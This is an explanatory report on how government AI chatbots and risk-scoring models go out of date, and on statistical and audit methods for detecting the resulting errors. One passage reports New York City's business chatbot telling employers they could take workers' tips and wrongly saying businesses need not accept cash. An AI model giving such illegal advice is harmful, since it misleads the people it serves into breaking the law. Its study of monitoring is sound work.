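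The answer depends first on whether the system searches the web. Some services search for every question, while others let the model decide. Liu and colleagues gave ten models a web search tool, and the models used it for anywhere from 13.5% to more than 99% of questions. GPT-5.2 Chat searched for 81% of questions about local government but only 19% of those about national government. A model that does not search relies on the hundreds of old pages in its training data and answers €1,000.

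If the system does search, it usually looks for similar text by converting the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers and returning the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that when an agency amends a policy from "30 days" to "60 days", both versions are almost equally similar to a question about it, so the updated page and the old leaflet would both rank high. An official notice announcing the change could rank much lower if it uses different words. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) gives an example from software security, in which the notice that a fault had been repaired ranked 420th among 2,300 documents.

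The software then adds the passages it has found to the model's input, and the model writes an answer. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. Training on hundreds of old pages has made "€1,000" a likely answer, but the text in the model's input usually has more influence. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the correct answer had changed. Four open models followed an up-to-date document in 97–100% of trials.

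A yearly threshold may be a harder case than this suggests. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that retrieved text has the least influence on a model's answers about facts that change often. The quality of the text also matters. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier experiments. In the first, from 2021, researchers only swapped a name in the passage, and models kept their learned answer 47% of the time. In the second, from 2024, models were given fluent passages and followed them 96% of the time.

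| What the search returns | Figure in the training data | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Old | €1,000 |
| Updated page only | Old | €1,100 |
| Updated page and old leaflet | Old | Either |
| Old leaflet only | Old | €1,000 |
| Old leaflet only | New | Often €1,000 |

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that giving language models an outdated passage alongside the current one reduced their performance by at least 20%, even though the instructions gave each document's date and told the models to prefer the latest. The study tested models from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

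The last row shows why a newer model does not solve the problem. The model's training data may include the new limit, but the old leaflet can still override it. Ahmed and colleagues took 83 medical questions that GPT-5.5 had answered correctly without help and asked it each one again with a single outdated document. It then got 74 of them wrong.

An agency can instruct the model to follow the documents, which protects against outdated training data but makes outdated documents more dangerous. In the same study, an old document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers without such an instruction and 66% with it. For a Qwen model, the share rose from 37% to 75%.

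Putting a date on the leaflet would help only a little. Ahmed and colleagues tested models on 50 old documents, each with a question set at dates before and after the rule expired, and dates alone changed few answers. When the text also gave the rule's end date, the two larger models switched to the new answer in 47 to 50 of the 50 cases. A leaflet marked "valid until 31 December" would be much safer than one marked "January 2025". But the agency often cannot add this line when it stores the leaflet. As *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026) notes, a document is already in the collection by the time another replaces it, so someone has to go back and mark it.

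### Keeping the document collection current

Evrópuvefurinn, an Icelandic website that answers questions about the European Union, shows what happens when nobody updates a collection for over a decade. Experts wrote its 742 articles between 2011 and 2013. The University of Iceland runs the site, which is state-funded but editorially independent, and planned to relaunch it with a language model before a referendum scheduled for August 2026. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test before the launch, in which five reviewers with a background in European affairs judged the answers.

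With only the old articles to search, the model addressed the question in 48.5% of the reviewers' evaluations. In 87% of the failures, its answer included a statement that the material was insufficient, which would alert a reader to the gap. Reviewers also flagged an outdated source in 16 of 262 answers, a problem that readers could more easily overlook. An archive from 2013 contains nothing about a debate that began in 2026, but it can supply an outdated answer about a rule that has changed since 2013.

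Answers written with web search addressed the question in 91.5% of evaluations, but reviewers flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35% of the answers. Giving the model a list of trusted websites only raised the share of citations to those sites from 12% to 21%.

Deleting old documents would fix the answer about the €1,100 limit, but it would leave the agency without the rules for earlier years. France's standard corporate tax rate, for example, was 33⅓% in 2018 and has been 25% since 2022. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, asked 209 questions about past French tax rules. Models answered 2.7% correctly when they could search only the current tax code and 98.3% when they could search every version, each stored with its dates. The low score is partly due to the researchers' choice of questions that the current text could not answer.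 The high score is more informative, because successive versions often differ by a single number and the system still found the right one.

A simpler remedy is to rank newer documents higher. When Ahmed and colleagues tested this, the share of correct answers that old documents overturned fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points, provided the dates were accurate. Wrong dates could make matters worse. If someone uploads last year's leaflet again in March and the software records March as its date, the leaflet will look newer than the page that replaced it.

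### When the supplier replaces the model

An agency that rents a language model does not fully control when the model changes. The supplier may update the model without renaming it, or retire it and force the agency to choose another. In either case, the agency's chatbot may keep the same name and web page. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had changed considerably within a few months.

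More recent tests show how much replacing a model could change an agency's answers. In the CIVI test, GPT-5.2 Chat answered 68% of questions correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 73%. The newer model also used search for 70% of questions, compared with 47% for the older one. An agency that switched would probably get better answers overall, but they would depend more on the documents the search returned and less on training data. Liu and colleagues tested the two models side by side with the same search tool, not in a working service before and after a switch.

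Even changing a setting can affect how well a model applies the law. Some models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. When Huang and colleagues turned this mode on for Qwen3-30B, its score on cases under older law fell from 29% to 2%. For GPT-5.4, more reasoning raised the score from 2% to 24%. Scores on general reasoning tests hardly predicted how well a model would do on these cases, so an agency cannot rely on a supplier's published results to judge whether a new version will handle the agency's rules better.

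A new model can also make new errors even when its average score rises. Suppose the old model answers 850 of an agency's 1,000 test questions correctly and the new one 880. The new model may have answered 90 questions correctly that the old one got wrong, but failed 60 that the old one got right. If most of those 60 concern housing benefit, people who ask about housing are worse off, and officials who had learned where the old model was unreliable will be checking the wrong answers. The agency can find these errors by comparing both models' answers to the same fixed set of questions.

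Agencies may face this choice often. In papers published between May and September 2026, Prior and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 and 5.2, Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and 5.4, and Ahmed and colleagues tested GPT-5.5. The range of versions reflects how quickly one supplier releases models, though not how soon it withdraws old ones.

### Chatbots in New York and Canada

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023. Within six months, journalists found that it gave illegal advice. It told employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips. In another answer, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Businesses are being told to break the law*, it said that no city regulation required businesses to accept cash, although the city had passed a law in 2020 requiring them to.

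The cash answer was wrong when the service opened and the law did not change afterwards, so the error was not drift. Training text from before 2020 may have contributed to it. A recent change in the law is also an implausible explanation for the chatbot's advice that restaurants could safely serve cheese a rat had bitten. Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reports that Mayor Eric Adams admitted the answers were "wrong in some areas" but kept the chatbot online. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would close it to save money, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

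Canada's tax agency had a chatbot, Charlie, that followed fixed rules instead of using a language model (CFJC Today, *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI*, 2025). In 2025 the auditor general asked it six questions and got two correct answers, while other public AI tools answered five of the six correctly. She told a parliamentary committee that the agency had given Charlie only general information on personal income tax (openparliament.ca). Charlie therefore lacked material on business tax from the start, so this gap is again not a case of drift.

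The Canada Revenue Agency replaced the old version of its chatbot, Charlie, with a generative one in November 2025. It had planned to expand the chatbot's sources from 6,000 web pages to over 18,000, according to the agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025). The expansion should close many of the gaps, but it also triples the number of pages that someone has to keep current.

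*The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (Unpublished, 2025) reports that the new version was about 90% accurate in tests before its release. The Canada Revenue Agency said it could not confirm accuracy in real use without reviewing every interaction, according to *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (iPhone in Canada, 2025). An exact figure would require a full review, but a random sample would give a good estimate. If reviewers checked 400 randomly chosen answers and found 90% correct, the true rate would probably be within about three percentage points of that. Repeating the check every few months would show whether accuracy was falling.

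Neither New York nor the Canadian agency appears to have published such a series. The available Canadian figures (70% in earlier internal testing, a third in the audit and 90% before the new release) come from different tests of two systems, so they do not form a trend. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the chatbots became less accurate as rules changed.

### Whether software is easier to update than staff

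Supporters of these systems can reply that human officials also go out of date, and that retraining them takes longer than replacing a web page. The Canadian audit gives this argument some support. Auditors made 167 calls to the tax agency's contact centres between February and May 2025. Staff correctly answered only 17% of general questions about individual tax and just over 54% of those about business tax or benefits, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency's contact centres*. Even an imperfect chatbot could do better, although these results partly reflect poor management, since accuracy made up less than 9% of an employee's performance score.

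The German experiment also supports the reply, because the collection of dated statutes greatly improved the answers without retraining. An agency that maintains such a collection could add a new threshold within a day, which would correct every later answer about it.

Ordinary web search is less dependable. In the CIVI test, the best model answered 78% of questions correctly. Five volunteers with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 93%, though few officials at a busy counter have that much time. Liu and colleagues traced 72% of the models' errors to cases where the model had not searched or had not found the official page. In roughly another quarter of the errors, the model had found the page but still answered wrongly. The test did not separate outdated answers from other mistakes.

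A shared collection also spreads mistakes as quickly as corrections. If the chatbot relies on an old leaflet, it may give thousands of people the same wrong figure, whereas if one employee relies on it, a colleague may give a different answer and someone may notice the contradiction.

Fast updates help only if someone knows that an update is needed. A new benefit threshold is easy to notice because it has a legal text and a starting date. But suppose a local office begins to ask for an extra document because a form of fraud has become common, and nobody changes the website. The chatbot will quote the official page accurately and send people to the office without the document they need, a problem the counter staff will know about after the first morning.

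## Statistical alarms that work before outcomes are known

Counter staff can learn within a morning that claimants now need an extra document, but an agency's technical staff see little beyond forms and scores, and may wait years for outcome data. Several monitoring methods therefore use only the data an agency has on the day a case arrives: the case's features, the model's score and the data used to build the model. Banks have used the simplest of these methods since at least the 1990s, because borrowers can take years to default.

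### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) measures how far scores have moved since developers built the model. An analyst divides the scores into bands, works out the share of cases in each band then and now, and adds up one term per band:

PSI = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Both factors are positive if a band has grown and negative if it has shrunk, so any change raises the total. Suppose a benefits agency chose four bands that each held 25% of claims when its model was new.

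| Score band | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new ÷ old) | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 25% | 40% | +0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
| Second | 25% | 30% | +0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Highest risk | 25% | 10% | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.23 |

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index and its usual thresholds to Lewis (1994). In Lewis's example, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a value above 0.25 may mean the model needs rebuilding. By these thresholds, the agency should investigate its PSI of 0.23.

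Potgieter and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary because Lewis did not link them to a defined size of shift or to chance variation. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, notes that people use them without regard to how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes. The choice of bands also affects the PSI. If the agency merged its two lower bands and its two upper bands, the shares would go from 50% each to 70% and 30%, and the PSI for the same claims would be 0.17.

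The number of cases matters even more. When nothing has changed, chance produces an average PSI of roughly (number of bands − 1) ÷ (number of cases). For 50 cases in ten bands, that is 0.18, enough for an investigation on Lewis's scale. Potgieter and colleagues simulated this situation a million times, and the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of the runs. With 500 cases and a real shift equivalent to a PSI of 0.1, it reached 0.25 in only 0.03% of runs. They count the second result as a failure to detect the shift. But a shift of 0.1 may not harm a model, and on Lewis's scale it warrants an investigation at most.

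The PSI also doesn't show whether scores have gone up or down. If the agency's shares had moved to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% instead, with most claims now in the riskier bands, the total would still be 0.23. An analyst has to look at the separate bands to see the direction.

Analysts can also check for data faults easily by calculating the same index for each feature. In Allegheny County, where database queries wrongly returned zeros, comparing live inputs with the development data might have shown that too many parents appeared to have no jail bookings.

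### Classifiers that tell old cases from new

Checking one feature at a time can miss a change in how features combine. Suppose half of all claimants are under 30 and half rent privately, and these shares stay the same over time. If renters were once split equally between the two age groups but are now all under 30, the PSI for each feature is still zero.

A classifier two-sample test can detect this kind of change. The agency would proceed as follows:

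1. Take 10,000 claims from the development data and 10,000 from this month, and label them "old" and "new".
2. Train a second model on half of these claims to predict the label.
3. Have it predict the label of the other 10,000.
4. Compare its accuracy with 50%, the result of pure guessing.

Random guesses would be right between 49% and 51% of the time in about 95% of such tests, so an accuracy of 52% is strong evidence that something has changed. In the example with renters, a classifier could reach 75%. The analyst can start looking for what changed in the features the classifier relies on most.

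Neither the PSI nor this test can show whether a change is harmful. A new question on the form might make old and new claims easy to tell apart even if the risk model ignores the answer. In *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, Mougan Navarro (2025) proposes instead comparing how much each feature contributed to each prediction. A feature that the model ignores contributes nothing, so a change in it should not trigger an alarm. He reports that this method is more sensitive to changes in a model's behaviour than comparing the data directly.

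### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Other methods try to estimate accuracy itself from the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its most likely answer. A model that gives a claim a 10% chance of being wrong is 90% confident that the claim is correct. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions.

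The simplest takes the average confidence as the estimate, so a model that is 90% confident on average should be right 90% of the time. Another version starts from the accuracy on old data and adjusts it by the change in confidence:

estimated accuracy now = accuracy on old data + (average confidence now − average confidence on old data)

If accuracy was 88% and average confidence has fallen from 92% to 87%, the new accuracy estimate is 83%. This allows for a model that was always somewhat overconfident. The third version uses a confidence cutoff chosen to separate right answers from wrong ones in the old data. If the model was right in 88% of old cases, and its confidence was above 0.7 in 88% of all old cases, the cutoff is 0.7. If 80% of new cases are above 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 80%.

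All three assume that the model's confidence scores are still as reliable as they were when it was new. At the imaginary benefits agency with 100,000 claims a year, wrong claims rose from 2,280 to 5,100 while the forms and scores stayed the same, so an estimate based on the scores would still have been 2,280.

### Disagreement between models

If developers train several models on the same data, the models will mostly agree about familiar cases, because the data leave little room for different answers. They will disagree more about unfamiliar cases. After a factory closure, one model might estimate a 55-year-old skilled worker's risk of long-term unemployment at 20% and another at 45%, if the training data contained few such people. More disagreement than usual therefore suggests that the predictions have little basis in the training data.

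*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into an alarm called D3M. Instead of training many separate models, D3M gives a neural network's last layer a range of plausible outputs for each case. It draws from these ranges to produce many slightly different sets of predictions. To find the normal level of disagreement, D3M takes many batches of old cases that the developers held back. For each batch, it calculates how often each set of predictions differs from the main model's answers and records the highest rate. Once the model is in use, D3M does the same with new cases and raises an alarm if the highest rate is above, say, 90% of those recorded for old batches.

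Unlike Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, D3M does not need the original training data after launch, which would help an agency that has to delete old claimants' records. The researchers compared D3M with seven other methods on three datasets where they knew the model did worse on the new cases. The table shows how often four of the methods raised an alarm when given 50 new cases.

| Method | Heart disease records from different hospitals | Newly collected photos of objects | Tissue images from different hospitals |
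|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the model's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

No method was best on every dataset. The classifier test was nearly perfect on the heart records, the data most like an agency's files, but almost never detected the change in the photos. D3M's result for heart disease varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs.

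Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on hospital records, using a model that predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. They trained it on patients from before 2018 and monitored it on later patients in half-year periods. The model's performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few false alarms compared with the other methods. When they trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and monitored it on a growing share of older patients, performance dropped clearly and all the methods raised the alarm. An agency would want alarms to track performance like this, but the researchers created the harmful shift themselves by leaving older patients out of the training data. D3M's mathematical guarantee also assumes that the true link between inputs and outcomes has not changed, so it covers only shifts in the inputs.

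### Following a gradual change

Koebler and colleagues designed their own method for slow changes. It matches each new case with the most similar cases from the previous period, matches those with cases from the period before, and continues back to the most recent cases with known outcomes. The method uses those outcomes to estimate the new case's outcome, then compares the estimates with the model's predictions to estimate the model's accuracy. An estimate is uncertain if the old cases it is based on had different outcomes. When the average uncertainty passes a limit, the method flags the most uncertain cases so that people can find their true outcomes.

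The table shows how far each estimate of accuracy was from the truth, on average, in two tests. In one, the researchers gradually turned handwritten digits upside down. In the other, they applied seven increasingly strong distortions, such as blur, to photos.

| Method | Rotated digits | Distorted photos |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 49.3 points | 9.5 points |
| Change in confidence | 51.8 points | 9.5 points |
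| Confidence cutoff | 48.4 points | 6.6 points |
| Gradual matching | 9.9 points | 5.4 points |
| Gradual matching with some true outcomes | 7.2 points | 4.9 points |

The confidence methods failed badly on the digits. An upside-down 6 looks like a 9, so a model can give the wrong answer with high confidence. On the photos, the cutoff did nearly as well as gradual matching.

Koebler and colleagues also used school yearbook portraits. Their model, trained on portraits from 1930–34, classified students as male or female. Its accuracy held until 1966, then fell sharply, and had partly recovered by 1996. One likely reason is that male students' hair around 1980 resembled women's hair around 1930. Only gradual matching produced estimates that showed the drop.

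Finding the true outcomes it requests can take a lot of work. In tests on artificial data, it made 10 to 15 requests over 100 periods, while choosing cases at random took 22 to 35. But each request covered half of that period's cases, so people had to check 5% to 7.5% of all cases. For the benefits agency, 5% would mean 5,000 investigations a year instead of 1,000.

### Eleven years of loans

The largest of these tests, in Solozobov's *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), used 1,370,742 loans made between 2008 and 2018 by Lending Club, an American lender. As a stress test, Solozobov fitted a simple model to the 2008 loans to predict defaults, then left it unchanged for the next ten years. Each year, four monitors compared the new loans with those from 2008, measuring the PSI of the scores, the PSI of the features, how uncertain the predictions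 were and how far the model's confidence had shifted. The software combined their results into one alarm level.

| Year | Loans | Share that defaulted | PSI of scores | PSI of features | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 4,716 | 13% | 0.01 | 0.51 | Low |
| 2011 | 21,721 | 15% | 0.24 | 1.40 | Critical |
| 2013 | 134,807 | 16% | 1.03 | 1.89 | Critical |
| 2015 | 376,905 | 20% | 0.62 | 1.44 | Critical |
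| 2017 | 177,325 | 27% | 0.82 | 1.68 | Critical |

The features had moved well past Lewis's upper threshold within a year, and the alarm stayed at "critical" from 2011 to the end. Solozobov gives no figures on whether the model's predictions got worse, so these results cannot show whether the alarm was justified. The rising default rate does not show this either, because the model may have predicted some of the increase.

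He then deliberately corrupted the data by adding random noise to three features, including income. This raised the PSI of the features by up to 1.84 and that of the scores by up to 0.92. But he measured these increases against the same loans without noise, a comparison that no lender could make in practice. In 2013, the noise lowered two of the four measures. The noise never changed the alarm level, because its effect either was too weak to trigger another monitor or came in years when the level was already critical.

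In a separate test, Solozobov left the features alone and reversed the recorded outcome of 3% of loans in 2009, rising to 25% from 2013 onwards. None of the four measures changed in any year, which was certain in advance because the monitors never use outcomes. He presents the test as a check that the software works as intended.

### Why some failures leave no trace in the inputs

Better software could not have detected the reversed outcomes, and the same limit applies to every method described so far. The model stays fixed after launch, so a case's features fully determine its score. The old training data do not change either. An alarm that uses only features, scores and training data can therefore respond only to changes in the features.

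Suppose the mix of cases, P(X), stays the same while P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome for given features, changes. A batch of new cases is then statistically no different from a batch of old ones, so any number the alarm calculates from it will have the same distribution as before. An alarm that used to go off by chance in 5% of weeks will still go off in 5% of weeks, even if the model has become useless.

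At the benefits agency, the PSI would therefore have been close to zero, the classifier would have been correct about half the time, and the models would have disagreed no more than usual, so combining these methods would not have helped.

The argument applies only if the inputs have not changed at all, but many shifts in the relationship between inputs and outcomes also change the inputs. In the yearbooks, long hair became a weaker sign that a student was female, but it also became more common, and gradual matching could follow that change. A pure prevalence shift usually changes the inputs too, because more cases of the risky type arrive.

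Recording another feature can also make a hidden change visible, but the agency has to think of it before the change happens. Suppose that, among claims with identical forms, 5% come from people who sublet their home, and 20% of those claims are wrong, compared with 2% of the others. The overall error rate is 2.9%. If the share of people who sublet rises to 25%, the error rate becomes 6.5%, although the forms look the same. If the agency had asked about subletting on the form, it would have seen the share rise from 5% to 25%, a PSI of 0.37.

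Missing information of this kind seems to be common in the sort of data governments hold. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) states that relationship shifts are common in tabular data (records with rows and columns) because of missing variables and hidden influences. With images, input shifts are more typical, since people label the same picture the same way wherever it comes from. The paper's experiments cover 7,650 shifts between places in American census data on income, moving house and public health insurance.

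These were differences between places, not changes over time, and the paper gives the prevalence of relationship shifts as background to its experiments, so it cannot show how often an agency's model will fail in this way. It still suggests caution about the results for D3M and gradual matching, which come largely from images. An agency that works with forms may face more of the shifts that these methods cannot detect.

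### Harmless changes and ignored alarms

Monitors also raise alarms when nothing is wrong, and collecting more data can make this worse. Suppose the four bands at the benefits agency move from 25% each to 25.5%, 25.2%, 24.8% and 24.5%. The PSI is about 0.0002, too small to act on. With 1,000 claims, a standard significance test would find nothing unusual. With 100,000 claims, the same test would flag the change, because a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tries.

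A significance test checks whether the old and new populations are exactly the same, which they almost never are over time. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) cites the view that requiring an exact match is too strict, because the large samples common in practice make minuscule changes detectable. Solozobov cites a 2022 study by Eck and colleagues, who examined supply-chain models in use. Every test of one common type gave a highly significant result, but none of the changes mattered to the business.

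Even when a monitor is fairly good, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose a government runs 200 models and 10 of them have got worse. A monitor detects 70% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones, rates similar to those in tests of D3M. It will raise 26 alarms, 19 of them false, and miss 3 of the failing models. Monitoring many features separately produces even more false alarms. An agency that tests 40 features every week at the usual 5% significance level should expect about two false alarms a week, or roughly 100 a year.

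Staff who receive that many false alarms may stop reading them, a problem called alarm fatigue. Solozobov mentions this risk, as do Nguyen and colleagues, but neither measured how staff respond. In the Lending Club results, for example, an analyst would have seen "critical" for three years running by 2014, and another "critical" would have conveyed nothing new. The University of Michigan's hospital turned off its sepsis alerts in 2020 when they overwhelmed nurses.

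Comparing each year with the one before would raise fewer alarms, but could hide a slow change. If the agency's four bands had moved from 25% each to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% in five equal yearly steps, the PSI for each year would have been about 0.01, while comparing the final year with the original data would give 0.23. An agency can use both, with the yearly comparison to spot sudden breaks and the comparison with the original data to track the total change.

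Another remedy is to decide in advance how much change is tolerable. Potgieter and colleagues propose a test of whether any band's share has moved by more than a chosen limit, such as five percentage points, with a threshold that adjusts to the number of cases and bands. A move from 25% to 25.5% would then be acceptable however many claims the agency had. The limit also caps the change in overall risk if the risk within each band stays the same, which the agency cannot confirm without outcome data. For example, if the four bands have risks of 1%, 4%, 10% and 25%, shifts of up to five points per band can change the overall risk by at most two points (5% of the sum of the four risks).

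## Checks that compare decisions with outcomes

To tell whether the risk within a score band has changed, an agency has to know what happened to some of the people in that band. The table lists five checks that compare a model's output with later facts or known answers.

| Check | What it can catch | Earliest result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Wrong decisions of any kind, including missed cases | When the audits end | Staff time, and trouble for people who did nothing wrong |
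| Predicted against actual rates | Scores that have become too high or too low | When outcomes arrive | Low, if the agency already records outcomes |
| Baseline forecast | A model that no longer beats a simple rule | When outcomes arrive | Very low |
| Fixed test set | Changes in the software or in a supplier's model | The same day | Writing the answers and keeping them current |
| Overturned appeals | Errors that people notice and contest | Usually months later | Low for the agency, higher for the people who appeal |

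### Random audits of selected and unselected cases

The imaginary benefits agency already investigates the 1,000 claims with the highest scores, but it lacks a random sample of the other 99,000. Suppose it audits 590 of them a year, chosen at random. Auditors should find about 12 errors a year while 2% of those claims are wrong, and about 30 once the rate has risen to 5%. The agency could then estimate that about 4,950 unselected claims are wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3,200 to 6,700. That estimate is imprecise, but it would show that errors had risen even though investigators were finding fewer.

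An audit of this kind works even when the auditor has not anticipated the cause of the errors, because a relationship shift, a rise in prevalence and a faulty database query all lead to more wrong decisions. The audited cases also give the agency training data on the kinds of claim its model overlooks. Auditors should not see the model's score, because it could influence what they find. They can still miss errors they don't know how to recognise, as the IRS found when specialists re-examined very high earners.

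### How many audits are enough

Statisticians work out the number of audits from the smallest rise the agency wants to detect, here from an error rate of p₁ to p₂:

audits in each period = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so the test will indicate a change 5% of the time when there has been none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it happens. For a rise from 2% to 3%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0487 ÷ 0.0001, or about 3,800 audits in each period.

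| Rise in wrong decisions | Audits in each period |
|---|---|
| 2% to 2.5% | 13,800 |
| 2% to 3% | 3,800 |
| 2% to 4% | 1,140 |
| 2% to 5% | 590 |

If one audit takes four hours, 3,800 audits would take about nine people a year to complete. If an agency's long record of random audits has already established the old rate of 2%, it needs only about 1,750 new audits to detect a rise to 3%.

A rise in errors is much harder to detect in a small group. A group that makes up 5% of claims will contribute only about 190 of the 3,800 audits. If the group's error rate rose from 2% to 3%, auditors would expect to find about six errors in those audits instead of four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test would detect this rise only about one time in ten. The group's error rate would have to reach about 8% before the agency had an 80% chance of noticing.

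Drawing extra cases from the group helps only up to a point. With 100,000 claims a year, the group has 5,000, and the agency would have to audit about three-quarters of them to detect a rise to 3%. It is more realistic to combine several years of audits, which delays the answer, or to accept that the audits will detect only large changes.

The agency should still count the group separately. If the group's error rate rises from 2% to 20% while everyone else's stays the same, the overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.9%, and 3,800 audits would fail to detect that increase more than a quarter of the time. But within the group, auditors would find about 38 errors instead of four.

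### Predicted rates, baselines and test sets

A cheaper check is to compare predicted and actual rates for each score band every year, as the annual reviews of the PATTERN prison score do. At the benefits agency, this would have shown that the scores of investigated claims were too high, but it would have missed the errors among claims that were not investigated.

The comparison also can't be made until the outcomes are known. Dolin and colleagues describe how medical researchers shorten the wait with a surrogate, an earlier event that stands in for the one they care about. For example, they may count patients who return to hospital within 30 days when they want to know how many return within 90. An employment service could likewise count who is still out of work after three months instead of waiting a year. But the relationship between the surrogate and the final outcome can also change.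 In a recession, a larger share of the people out of work at three months will still be out of work at a year.

Comparing a model with a baseline forecast helps show whether the model is outdated or the year was harder to predict. Suppose a model's forecasts of hospital admissions missed by 5% last year and by 10% this year. If the error from just repeating last week's figure rose from 8% to 16%, this year was harder to predict. If that error stayed at 8%, the model has become less accurate than repeating last week's figure. For a scoring model, the baseline could be a short formula with three or four inputs, which the agency refits each year.

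A fixed test set mainly reveals changes in the system rather than in society. A scoring formula always gives the same scores to the same stored cases, so a different result means someone has altered the software or a data connection. For a rented language model, running the test set weekly would often reveal a change the supplier had not announced.

However, the correct answers also go out of date, so someone has to revise them whenever the law changes. Otherwise the test will mark an outdated answer as right and a current one as wrong. The agency should also keep the questions private. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) encourages federal agencies to make sure vendors have not trained a system directly on the test data.

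### Why the share of successful appeals can mislead

Agencies that let people appeal already have a partial check, because they know how often reviewers overturn decisions. But this overturn rate covers only the people who appeal. In the invented example below, reviewers are always right.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused claims | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 200 | 600 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 50 | 60 |
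| Appeals against correct refusals | 100 | 140 |
| Overturn rate | 33% | 30% |

Wrong refusals have tripled, yet the overturn rate has fallen. This can happen if the new errors mostly affect people who rarely appeal, such as people who moved and never received the letter. The rate can also rise without decisions getting worse. If a charity had helped another 50 wrongly refused people to appeal in the first year, the overturn rate would have been 50% instead of 33%.

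A random check of refusals that nobody appealed would fix this at modest cost. If the agency reviewed 400 a year, it would find about 6 wrong refusals in the first year and 22 in the second. It would need a separate check on approvals, because people do not appeal when they are wrongly approved.

The reasons people give in their appeals may be more useful than the rate. Twenty successful appeals from tenants of the same new housing scheme could point to a fault long before any percentage changed noticeably.

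### Looking every month without crying wolf

The sample sizes above are for a single test on a date the agency has fixed in advance. Most managers would want to test more often. But if an agency tests a fresh sample every month at the 5% level and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

Adding each new case to a growing total does not solve the problem. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) shows this with simulated data and a standard confidence limit designed to be wrong 10% of the time. The limit kept to that rate when calculated once, but soon exceeded it when recalculated after every observation. Analysts can compensate by dividing the 10% among all the planned tests, but each test is then stricter, so real changes take longer to detect.

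The method that Podkopaev and Ramdas propose raises an alarm when

lower limit for the current error rate > upper limit for the old error rate + tolerated increase

The upper limit comes from cases that the developers held back before launch. The lower limit changes as new outcomes arrive, and its formula keeps it valid at all times simultaneously, not just on a chosen date. Suppose a model was wrong in 10% of the held-back cases, the margin of uncertainty is 2.5 percentage points, and the agency will tolerate an increase of 5 points. The alarm will sound only when the data show with high confidence that the current error rate is above 17.5%. If the agency sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 5%, however often staff check.

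The tolerated increase lets the method ignore harmless changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested several distortions of handwritten digits and tolerated a rise of 10 percentage points in the error rate. Of these distortions, only shifting the digit within the image consistently raised the error rate by more than that, although to a person it looked like the mildest change.

However, a long good record can hide a recent decline, because the method tracks the average error since monitoring began. If a model's error rate is 10% over 10,000 cases and then jumps to 30%, the average will not reach 17.5% until another 6,000 cases have come in. To avoid this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every point in time and acting on the first one that raises an alarm. This weakens the guarantee, which no longer limits the chance of ever having a false alarm and only sets a minimum for the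 average time until one.

Both versions need true outcomes, which should come from random audits and not just from the cases the model flagged.

### When treatment prevents the predicted outcome

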